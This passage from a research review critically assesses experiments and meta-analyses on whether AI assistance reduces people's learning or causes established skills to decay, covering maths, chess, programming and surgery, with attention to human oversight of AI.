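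The first of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared among the practice problems in both fraction experiments. The second, (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4), uses the same sum. Anyone who had worked out a few minutes earlier that 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12 had a head start on both.

Practice is a less convincing explanation for the gap in the reading experiment. Five multiple-choice questions are unlikely to teach adults much about reading, although they may teach something about this type of question. The gap was 13 points, which suggests another cause. However, this experiment is the smallest, and its pretest was a single question.

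Liu and colleagues favour reduced effort as the explanation. The results fit this, but skipping is an ambiguous sign of reduced effort. In the second fraction experiment, the AI group skipped 10 per cent of the test problems and got 19 per cent wrong, while the control group skipped 7 per cent and got 16 per cent wrong. Extra skips and extra mistakes therefore each account for about half of the gap in correct answers. The researchers treat skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. That seems too strong, because a person who finds a problem hard has more reason to skip it, particularly when the fee is the same either way. A group with less practice would probably skip more even if it were just as motivated.

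Losing a tool halfway through a task may also be disruptive in itself. To allow for this in the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar too, with worked solutions to the pretest problems, and removed both sidebars at the same moment so that both groups saw the same change on the screen. But losing old examples is a much smaller loss than losing a tool that has been supplying the answers. The control group's sidebar may also have made their practice more useful, even though both groups had already seen the solutions once.

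None of these explanations would count as skill decay. If the control group did better because of practice, the AI group missed a very small amount of learning, or of revision, since most participants presumably learned fractions at school. If the AI group was trying less hard or was disrupted by the change, it still had the skill. To show skill decay, the researchers would have to find that the AI group did worse than before on equally hard problems, and still did worse after a washout, a break long enough for temporary effects to fade.

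A third group that spent the practice period on crosswords would have helped to separate the explanations, because it would have missed the practice without using AI. If the AI group did as well as the crossword group, missed practice could explain the whole gap. If the AI group did worse, reduced effort or disruption would be more likely.

### People who asked for the answers

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

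| Group | People | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% |

The researchers accept that comparing participants who asked for answers with those who asked for hints may not show cause and effect. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers might have tried less hard on the test anyway.

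The 37 people who had the AI but didn't use it scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though their sessions were nearly the same. Having an assistant and ignoring it is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, from the start. The pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but it consisted of three easy problems and could have missed one.

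Comparing only the randomly assigned groups is safer. If the assistant had no effect on the 12 per cent who ignored it, the whole 6-point gap must come from the other 88 per cent, who lost about 7 points on average. To find out whether answers do more harm than hints, the researchers would have to randomly assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints.

Liu and colleagues also report that people who asked for answers scored 10 points lower on the final test than on their own pretest, while the control group scored 1 point higher. The drop may not reflect a loss of skill, because the final test was harder. The paper's appendix shows that every pretest problem took one step (3/5 + 1/4, 2/3 × 1/2 and 1/2 ÷ 1/4), while two of the three final problems took two or three. Suppose that the harder test lowered everyone's score by 10 points, and that practising by hand raised the control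 group's score by 11. Both groups would then show the reported changes without anybody having become worse at fractions. Nobody knows the true figures, but the control group kept up its score on harder problems, so it had probably learned something between the two tests.

### Logic puzzles with a bonus

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave participants a financial reason to do well. They recruited 150 people with university degrees through Prolific and analysed the results of 124. Each puzzle had six objects and five rules, and participants had to put the objects in the only order that satisfied all the rules. They first worked alone for about eight minutes. In the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could buy help from a simulated AI, which revealed the correct position of one object at a time. Then everyone worked alone again.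 A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents at first and 18 cents in the last round. Each piece of help cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

In the last round, the three groups were about equally accurate. The group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group with expensive help and 92 for the group with no AI help. Wu and colleagues combined speed and accuracy by counting correctly placed objects per minute. From the first round to the last, this rate rose by 1.95 with no help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and no help was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

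People with access to cheap help may have improved less, but they did improve, as did almost everyone in the study. They also spent longer on each puzzle than the others, so they were not giving up. This result may differ from the skipping in Liu and colleagues' experiments because of the bonus, because the participants were more educated, or because each request cost something and supplied only part of a solution.

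With about 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. It would probably have missed gaps of the size Liu and colleagues found. The equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that AI use makes no difference.

The paper's abstract puts more weight on another result. People who asked for help scored lower in the last round, at 3.42 correct objects per minute, than people who had never asked, at 3.86. This has the same weakness as the comparison of answers with hints. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did, and they may have been the ones who found the puzzles easy. Once Wu and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial ability, the number of requests no longer predicted how much people improved, but the share of time they spent thinking before asking did. This relationship is uncertain too, because its 95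 per cent interval only just excluded zero, and included it once the researchers also adjusted for which group people were in.

### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin studied something closer to real work. They recruited 52 programmers through an online platform for small paid jobs and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the participants had used Trio before. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group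 did not.

This result is easier to interpret than the fraction results because it points to missed learning. Shen and Tamkin describe an "erosion" of understanding and debugging skills, but that is the wrong word because participants never had this knowledge. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, gave a better description when he told Lenharo that such people are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

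The screen recordings suggest why the programmers with AI learned less. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. The group without AI also had to fix more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio rather than from mistyping a name. The groups' quiz scores differed most on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code. Those questions resemble the oversight task more closely than anything else in these short experiments. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the results by question type, and the quiz came straight after the tasks.

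More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. At every level of experience, people without AI scored higher on average, so general experience doesn't seem to protect people when they learn something new with AI. This matters for professionals, who have to learn new tools throughout their careers.

Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users into six patterns of use, with average quiz scores from 24 to 86 per cent. The highest average came from only two people, who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the code. No pattern had more than seven people, and participants had again chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

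The effect could be smaller at work than in the study. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat $150 and asked them to finish as fast as possible, which encourages people to let the AI do everything, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The effect could also be larger with newer coding agents, which do more of the work unprompted. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with these agents, but did not test this.

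### Photographs of food, and other substitutes

All these experiments use paid volunteers who do simplified tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists convenience samples and short artificial tasks among the threats to external validity. There is some direct evidence on how much these threats matter.

Participants may use AI when they have been told not to. Shen and Tamkin first tried a different crowd-work platform, and in one pilot there, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25 per cent still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record people's screens. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other tools, and marked decimal answers wrong to discourage calculators, but they describe no similar check. Hidden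 AI use could have widened or narrowed the gap they found between groups. Control participants who cheated during practice would have missed the practice, which would narrow the gap, while cheating on the test would raise the score of whichever group did more of it.

AI agents that can take part in online studies on their own make this worse. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts such agents through standard psychology experiments, finds that an agent can complete an experiment without producing the patterns that people reliably show. Researchers may therefore be able to spot some of these agents for now.

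The choice of task can change the conclusion even with the same kind of participants. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowd-work website, 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. Its judgements came with an explanation, either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, participants predicted the AI's decision, which is a proxy task, an easily measured substitute for what researchers care about. In the other, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice in front of them.

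In the prediction task, 62 per cent preferred the AI that showed similar meals. When people made their own judgements, 63 per cent preferred the one that listed ingredients. In this second task, when the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw similar meals still got the right answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who saw ingredients. This difference matters most for oversight, and the prediction task did not show it. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, while people who have their own decision to make can ignore them. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even their more realistic task only involved paid participants looking at pictures of food, so it still differs from professional work.

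Experiments on what people can do after using AI often simplify the AI. Liu and colleagues gave their AI the solutions, and Wu and colleagues simulated one that was always right. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which tests people on game-like problems with and without help, also keeps variations in the assistant's correctness from affecting the results. This is sensible for isolating the effect of receiving help, but participants who never see a wrong answer get no practice at catching one.

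A separate body of experiments tests whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is much closer to oversight. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured this objectively. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

This matters because experts seem to make different mistakes from novices. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, reports that novices relied too much on AI and experts too little. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) describes the same contrast in earlier research and adds that professionals have trouble fitting AI into their established routines.

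If experts tend to ignore AI, they practice their skills more than crowdworkers who ask it for every answer, and the short experiments would exaggerate how much practice experts lose. Experts might ignore AI less after a year with a system that is nearly always right. Ignoring AI is also poor oversight, because an expert who overrules a correct system makes the result worse. Studies of novices alone could easily miss this failure.

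## Experiments and follow-ups lasting weeks or months

People who do badly on a test minutes after losing an AI assistant may or may not still do badly a month later. Psychologists who study practice distinguish performance, which is what people can do during practice or immediately after it, from learning, which is the relatively permanent change that lets them do it later and in other situations. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which the two diverged.

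Gaps in performance during training can later close on their own or reverse. In a 1969 experiment by Stelmach, people practised climbing a ladder with either long or short rests. Those with short rests climbed fewer rungs during training but had caught up after a delay, because they had been learning all along and tiredness had hidden it. By contrast, people who practise the same thing over and over usually do better during the session than people who spread their practice out, but remember less later.

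Liu and colleagues measured a drop in performance relative to the control group. If disruption caused the drop, it should disappear, as the ladder climbers' tiredness did. If missed practice caused it, the gap could last, or even widen if the control group retained its knowledge better. An immediate test can therefore exaggerate a lasting effect or miss one. Only a test after a washout period can distinguish these cases, and even a study that runs for months may not include such a test.

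### A term of maths lessons

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Some classes used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used a guided tutor built on the same model, with each problem's solution and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised with or without AI, and then everyone took an exam without laptops or notes. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

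| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the researchers' estimated effect. In relative terms, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The 17 per cent drop looks large partly because the exam was hard and everyone scored low. It amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, almost the same as the gap in Liu and colleagues' larger fraction experiment. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and made no significant difference to exam scores.

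These students were working for their grades, so the drop isn't limited to bored crowdworkers. But the experiment provides little evidence about how long the drop lasts. Although the study ran for a term, the exam came at the end of each of the four sessions, so it measured the gap after only a few minutes each time. The main analysis also pools the four sessions, so it doesn't show whether the gap grew from the first to the last.

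The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the plain chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. The paper's estimates imply that students who had the chatbot scored 36 points higher than the control group in practice on problems it always solved, and about 9 points lower on problems where it always made an error of logic. Students who spotted the errors and fell back on their own work should have roughly matched the control group, so many of them probably relied on the chatbot too much and accepted wrong answers. However, they were teenagers who were still learning the topic.

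The chatbot's errors don't seem to explain the exam results, because students did not do significantly worse on exam questions when the chatbot had made more errors on the matching practice problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did not get the practice.

### A surprise test after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Barcaui randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT and the other half to work without chatbots. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise 20-question test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 per cent and the other group 68.5 per cent, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 1.12).

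So a difference can exist weeks after people use AI. The study cannot show whether the difference grew or shrank over the 45 days, because nobody took a test at the start. A graph in the paper shows the ChatGPT group forgetting faster, but Barcaui drew it by setting both groups to 100 per cent on day zero and joining that point to their scores on day 45. The two groups could just as well have started 11 points apart and forgotten at the same rate.

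The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the work, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for the other students. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 1.1 points to 0.65 on a ten-point scale, so less study may account for about two-fifths of it. This estimate is rough because students who chose to study for longer may have differed in other ways. Saving time is a large part of ChatGPT's appeal, so the shorter hours are realistic, but they make the experiment a poor guide to how AI affects someone who works the same hours with or without it.

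Another problem is that Barcaui assigned each student one topic to present but tested them on the whole set. Some answers may therefore have reflected what students learned from their classmates' talks or already knew.

*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes an analysis with similar results from a much larger dataset of 3.2 million interactions with a computer tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they did persistently worse on later supervised tests. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes in how they studied could have contributed.

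### Twelve weeks of chess

A study in chess clubs gives better evidence that a gap can outlast the training. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) randomly assigned club members to use one of two versions of a training app for 12 weeks. Both versions alerted players when a position offered an especially good move, without revealing it, and explained the move afterwards if they missed it. One version also had a button that showed the best move. The study had 216 players, all with at least a year of training, according to an academic's summary of the paper (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*).

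*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30 per cent and the others by 64 per cent. The two groups still differed in tests weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Irritation at losing the button would hardly last for weeks, so the players who had it almost certainly learned less.

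They had also practised less, completing 24 per cent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have cut their gain from 64 per cent to about 49 per cent, which would explain less than half of the shortfall. The most likely explanation for the rest is that players who could ask to see the best move stopped looking for it themselves. The researchers found that requests for help did the most damage on positions that were difficult but within the player's ability, and made little difference on positions that were trivial or far too hard.

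Players in the experiment also came to ask for help more often, from about 5 times a game in the first week to about 11 by the twelfth, although many knew it was bad for their chess. This fits the loop that Liu and colleagues proposed, in which reliance leads to more reliance, but it would also fit players losing interest in a long training programme. Stronger players were no better than weaker ones at resisting the help button. Players who had already been spending more hours a week on chess still lost something, but less than the others.

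On average, though, both groups got better at chess, according to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. Glessmer notes that both also learned more than club members who stayed out of the study, although the members who joined may have been keener. Players with the button improved less than they otherwise would have, so they missed some learning rather than losing skill. Everyone in the experiment had some help from the AI, so it compares two ways of providing that help and cannot show how having AI help compares with having none.

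### Fake news, before and after the chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested people immediately after they used AI and again two weeks later. They recruited 105 people through Prolific for three sessions, two weeks apart, and analysed the 67 who completed all three and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fabricated, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

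From the first session to the last, accuracy just after the chatbot conversation fell by 15.3 percentage points, the figure reported in the paper's abstract. Accuracy at the start of a session, before participants had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The data are therefore compatible with no lasting decline, or with one as large as the figure in the abstract. Rani and colleagues think that people partly recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependence or tiredness caused at least some of the larger drop.

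Even the larger drop is hard to interpret, because no comparison group did the same sessions without AI, and it is unclear how much of the drop would have happened anyway. Participants may have become bored with a repetitive paid task. The fabricated news items may also have been harder in the last session, since they accounted for almost all of the decline in accuracy.

### Four months of essays

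In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) spread four essay-writing sessions over four months. In the first three sessions, a third of the 54 participants used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third had no tools. Eighteen people returned for the fourth session, in which the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions.

The researchers recorded participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They reported that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, remembered the least of what they had written and felt the least ownership of it. These differences did not fully disappear when ChatGPT users wrote without it in the fourth session. The researchers called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

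Only the fourth session of the study in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* can reveal a carry-over effect, and it split 18 people between two conditions. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. They also point out that people in the fourth session reused topics from earlier sessions, so familiarity could have affected both their essays and their brain activity. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also contains contradictory statements about which of the swapped groups quoted their own essays more accurately.

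Brain connectivity and quotation are also surrogate outcomes, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Weaker connectivity could reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy, and someone who cannot quote a sentence that ChatGPT wrote for them has not necessarily become a worse writer. To test whether people's writing had got worse, the researchers would have had to compare the quality of their unaided essays before and after months of ChatGPT use.

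### Asking people about their own skills

People are unreliable judges of whether AI has weakened their skills, so asking them is a poor substitute for testing them, even though it costs much less. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam and didn't notice. Those with the guided tutor wrongly believed that it had improved their results. The chess players correctly suspected that the button was holding them back, but questionnaires alone would not have shown which group was right.

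Written answers can also be interpreted in more than one way. Rani and colleagues sorted their participants into five types according to how they described the chatbot in the first and last sessions. One participant wrote at the end that they had been "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts. The paper uses the same quotations from this person to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

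In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. The "systematic accuracy decline" from 95 to 48 per cent in the paper's abstract is a decline across four maths problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem, not a decline over the six months. People could use ChatGPT on all four problems, so the scores don't measure unassisted performance.

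The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, some people joined or left between rounds, and there was no comparison group. Hümmer and colleagues accept that they can't draw causal conclusions. Their survey does allow a comparison of people's confidence with their results. On the hardest problem, respondents' belief that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. This matters for oversight because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it. But without a measurement from before respondents used AI, the survey can't show whether AI made them overconfident.

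Larger surveys have the further weakness of leaving cause and effect unclear. *PAUSE* cites Gerlich's study of 666 people, in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. AI may have weakened their critical thinking, or people who find critical thinking hard may use AI more.

### Answers, hints and feedback

Some trials in education find that AI helps. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2024) describes a randomized trial in four high-school classes. Students who did their homework in sessions with GPT-4 improved more in grammar than those with ordinary homework. Chen, Mackey and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor for mathematical proofs with 148 students. The tutor improved their homework but had no significant effect on their exams, much like the guided tutor in Turkey.

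*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant relation between the length of a trial and its effect. If harm built up steadily with use, longer trials should have worse results, so this is mild evidence against steady accumulation. It is only mild because the longer and shorter trials also differed in their students, subjects and tests. Following the same people over time would avoid those differences.

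The kind of help probably matters more. The chess experiment is the cleanest evidence, since the two versions of the app differed by a single button. The two Turkish chatbots differed in more than one way, since the guided tutor both gave hints and had the correct solutions. *HelpCoach* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that guides people towards asking for the specific help they need. People who used the guided version retained more of what they had learned.

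The effect of AI feedback may also depend on when people seek it. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, analysed 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players did better later when they had sought AI feedback on their failures, and worse when they had sought it on their successes. They were far more likely to seek it on their successes.

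### Customer service during outages

The best evidence that AI can leave people more capable comes from a workplace study of 5,172 customer-service agents (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). The agents' firm was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Tsipursky reports that the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, with especially large gains among newer and less skilled agents. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant kept some of their gains.

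An outage resembles the point in the fraction experiments when the sidebar disappeared. The agents still did better during outages than before they had the assistant, even though any disruption should have made them look worse. This evidence is weaker than a randomized test of retained skill, and an outage cannot show how long the gains would last if the firm permanently removed the assistant.

These agents learned even though the assistant gave them ready-made replies, so whether an assistant gives answers or hints does not fully explain whether people learn. Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could revise a reply, see how the customer reacted and then handle the next case. The students who copied a solution got no such feedback.

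The studies also differed in what people did without AI. In Turkey, students without AI spent the time on exercises their teachers had designed to prepare them for the exam. Customer-service agents without AI dealt with customers and may rarely have seen how the best agents handled difficult ones. AI may reduce learning when it replaces good practice and increase it when people would otherwise have had little instruction.

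Most people in these studies were still learning the skill in question. Novices have more to gain than experts from good examples, and a lot to lose by skipping practice that experts have already done. Newer agents accounted for much of the improvement in the customer-service result, so it offers little reassurance about experienced workers.

None of these studies tested working professionals, after a year of AI use, on a skill they had mastered before they began using it. The chess players had some established skill, but they trained for only 12 weeks and were still improving. Tsipursky also describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, in which those with AI were 19 per cent less likely to solve a management problem chosen because it was beyond the AI's abilities. Some of them evidently followed bad advice, but they had access to the AI during the task, so the experiment did not test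 whether using it had changed what they could do alone.

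## How established skills fade with disuse

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied what happens to skills that people learn and then stop using. Their research gives a first idea of how much skill professionals could lose, and how quickly, if an AI system takes over part of their work.

In a typical study, people train until they can do a task, take a test, stop practising for a while and take the test again. The time between the last practice and the later test is the retention interval. Researchers usually express the loss in standard deviations. An average trainee who loses one standard deviation falls to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

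### From one day to more than a year

The best-known synthesis is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that this meta-analysis drew on 189 results from 53 articles, and reproduces the averages for 178 of those results.

| Time without practice | Results | Average change (standard deviations) |
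|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Elsewhere, Tatel gives averages of −0.01 for the shortest interval and −1.40 for the longest. Each average comes from only three results, so neither version of the figures is precise.

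Across the 1998 data, longer breaks went with larger losses, with a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the break and the change in performance. But people who stopped for one to three months apparently lost less on average than people who stopped for a few days, probably because the studies of each length of break used different tasks. Some asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, for example, which people probably forget quickly. When Tatel repeated the analysis using only studies of physical movement skills from the same period, the loss of accuracy in the first week was 0.13 instead of 1.01.

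Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 111 results from 35 manuscripts on work-related training. The analysis, later published as a book chapter (Wang et al., 2013), found an average loss of 0.38, compared with 0.95 in the 1998 meta-analysis. The loss was only 0.08 after breaks of less than a day. After longer breaks it ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relation to their length. No break exceeded 180 days.

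Both meta-analyses found almost no loss within a day, which is further evidence that the drop Liu and colleagues measured was not ordinary forgetting.

The largest synthesis is Tatel's own, with 1,352 results from 457 sources. Tatel treated time as continuous and fitted a straight line. For measures of accuracy, it is roughly:

$$\text{change in standard deviations} = -0.25 - 0.08 \times \text{months without practice}$$

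At this rate, the loss after a year would be about 1.2 standard deviations. The monthly loss was 0.06 standard deviations for measures of speed and for those that mix speed and accuracy. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

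These estimates are uncertain. Of the 493 retention intervals in the main analysis, 218 were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. The length of the break explained about 14 per cent of the variation in true effects between accuracy results, so any particular skill may fade much faster or slower than estimated. For instance, *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that after a year's break, beginners kept 68 per cent of the reduction in errors they had achieved through training. Under Tatel's estimates for accuracy, they would have kept about 20 per cent.

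Tatel also included only skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation, golf and flying. Reading a scan or reviewing code would not have qualified, so the largest body of evidence on disuse leaves out many of the skills people need to oversee AI.

### Judgement, speed and unfamiliar tests

Mental skills may fade faster than physical ones. The 1998 meta-analysis found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. In Wang's data, as Tatel reports them, people lost 0.35 on tasks with high cognitive and low physical demands, and improved by 0.23 on tasks with low cognitive and high physical demands. This is concerning for oversight, which depends heavily on judgement.

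Wang and Tatel both found that people mostly retained skill at complex tasks better than at simple ones, and professional judgement is usually complex. The reason is uncertain. Complex tasks in Tatel's data were also more likely to come from real life, where people may care more about doing well.

The 1998 meta-analysis found a much larger loss for accuracy (1.02) than for speed (0.33). Tatel's monthly rates of loss for the two, 0.08 and 0.06, did not differ significantly. Accuracy and speed are hard to separate because people can trade one for the other. A surgeon returning from a break who works slowly to avoid mistakes may lose speed but not accuracy. Under time pressure, the same surgeon might lose accuracy instead.

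The loss also depends on how closely the later test resembles the training. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, trained 192 people to command a simulated naval force for about 17 hours, spread over either one week or two, then had them stop for eight weeks. When they returned, the two-week group did better than the one-week group on a mission they had practised, but not on a new one. Scores at the end of training correlated at 0.27 with later scores on the practised mission and at 0.14 with scores on the new one. If oversight is similar, performance on routine cases may be a poor guide to how someone would handle an unusual AI failure.

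### Overlearning and the expert's head start

Most people in retention studies have recently finished a course, while a professional may have used a skill for decades. Practice can continue to help after accuracy has stopped improving, because the task becomes faster and takes less attention. Tatel notes that most people do not reach this stage during training.

Experts would take longer than novices to fall below a minimum standard even if both lost skill at the same rate, because experts start with more skill. Suppose a newly trained doctor is 0.5 standard deviations above a hospital's minimum standard of accuracy and an experienced doctor is 2.5 above it. On Tatel's line, the new doctor would fall below the standard after about three months and the experienced doctor after about 28. The starting points in this example are invented, and the line comes mainly from trainees.

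The evidence is less clear on whether experts also lose skill more slowly. Researchers have often studied this through overlearning, continuing to practise after reaching a standard such as one perfect attempt. The 1998 meta-analysis found little evidence that overlearning reduced later loss, but 87 per cent of its studies did not report enough information to measure how much overlearning took place. An earlier meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper (1992) found that overlearning had a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations.

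The benefit of extra practice may be short-lived. Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005) point out in *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* that most of the studies of cognitive tasks in the 1992 meta-analysis tested people within a week. In their experiment, 130 students learned which countries ten cities were in, with either five or twenty rounds of practice. After one week, the students who had twenty rounds remembered 70 per cent and those who had five remembered 31 per cent. After nine weeks, the figures were 24 and 17 per cent, no longer a significant difference. Rohrer and Taylor found in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practice on the Retention of Mathematics* that six extra problems in one session made no difference one or four weeks later, but spreading practice out helped greatly at four weeks.

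Expertise may still protect against forgetting, despite these experiments. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish overlearning in a single session from mastery built up over a long time. Almost everybody knows the months of the year, for example, but few people learned them by repeating the list in one sitting. The researchers cite evidence that mastery does improve long-term retention. Years of spaced practice probably protect experts more than extra repetitions on any one day do.

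In one survey, 29 per cent of British eye surgeons reported difficulties when they resumed cataract surgery after an eight-month pandemic pause in routine operations, according to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Less experienced surgeons were more likely to report difficulties. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 articles, also lists a surgeon's skill before a break among the factors that affect how much skill is lost.

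But experienced doctors can lose skills too. The Australian review also describes an American assessment of doctors who wanted to return to practice. Only 24 per cent were competent to return with little or no further education, and older doctors and those who had been away longer tended to do worse. Some of the doctors may have been weaker before they left, so an assessment on return can't show how much of the shortfall came from the absence.

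### Why skills come back quickly

Someone who scores poorly after a long break may still retain part of the skill. In an early study that Tatel describes, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. He and other early experimenters, who often used themselves as subjects, relearned skills in less time than they had taken to learn them.

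Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for skill loss. The memory of how to perform the task may weaken without use, or later learning may make that memory harder to retrieve. Relearning could be quick in either case, because practice can build on a weakened memory, and a person may need only a few attempts to recover an inaccessible one.

Different parts of a skill can return at different rates. When the microsurgery trainees repeated the task immediately after their first attempt, they regained most of their lost speed, but their error counts and quality ratings were still worse than at the end of training.

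Relearning also makes skill loss harder to measure. A score averaged over ten attempts includes recovery during those attempts, so it understates how badly the first one went. This may partly explain why people did better after a break in 378 of Tatel's 1,352 results. However, 256 of those 378 came from breaks of a week or less, when people may still have been improving.

Quick relearning is more useful to a radiologist whose AI system is switched off for a month than to someone who takes over in an emergency. The radiologist can start with a few cases that a colleague checks.

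### A supervisor still sees the task

Unlike Swift, who stopped typing, someone who oversees AI still sees cases and the AI's answers, and may find out which answers were wrong. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) distinguish between giving up a task and giving up only parts of it. A surgeon with an AI assistant may continue to operate while making fewer of the decisions. The surgeon would then get plenty of manual practice but might get less practice in using their judgement.

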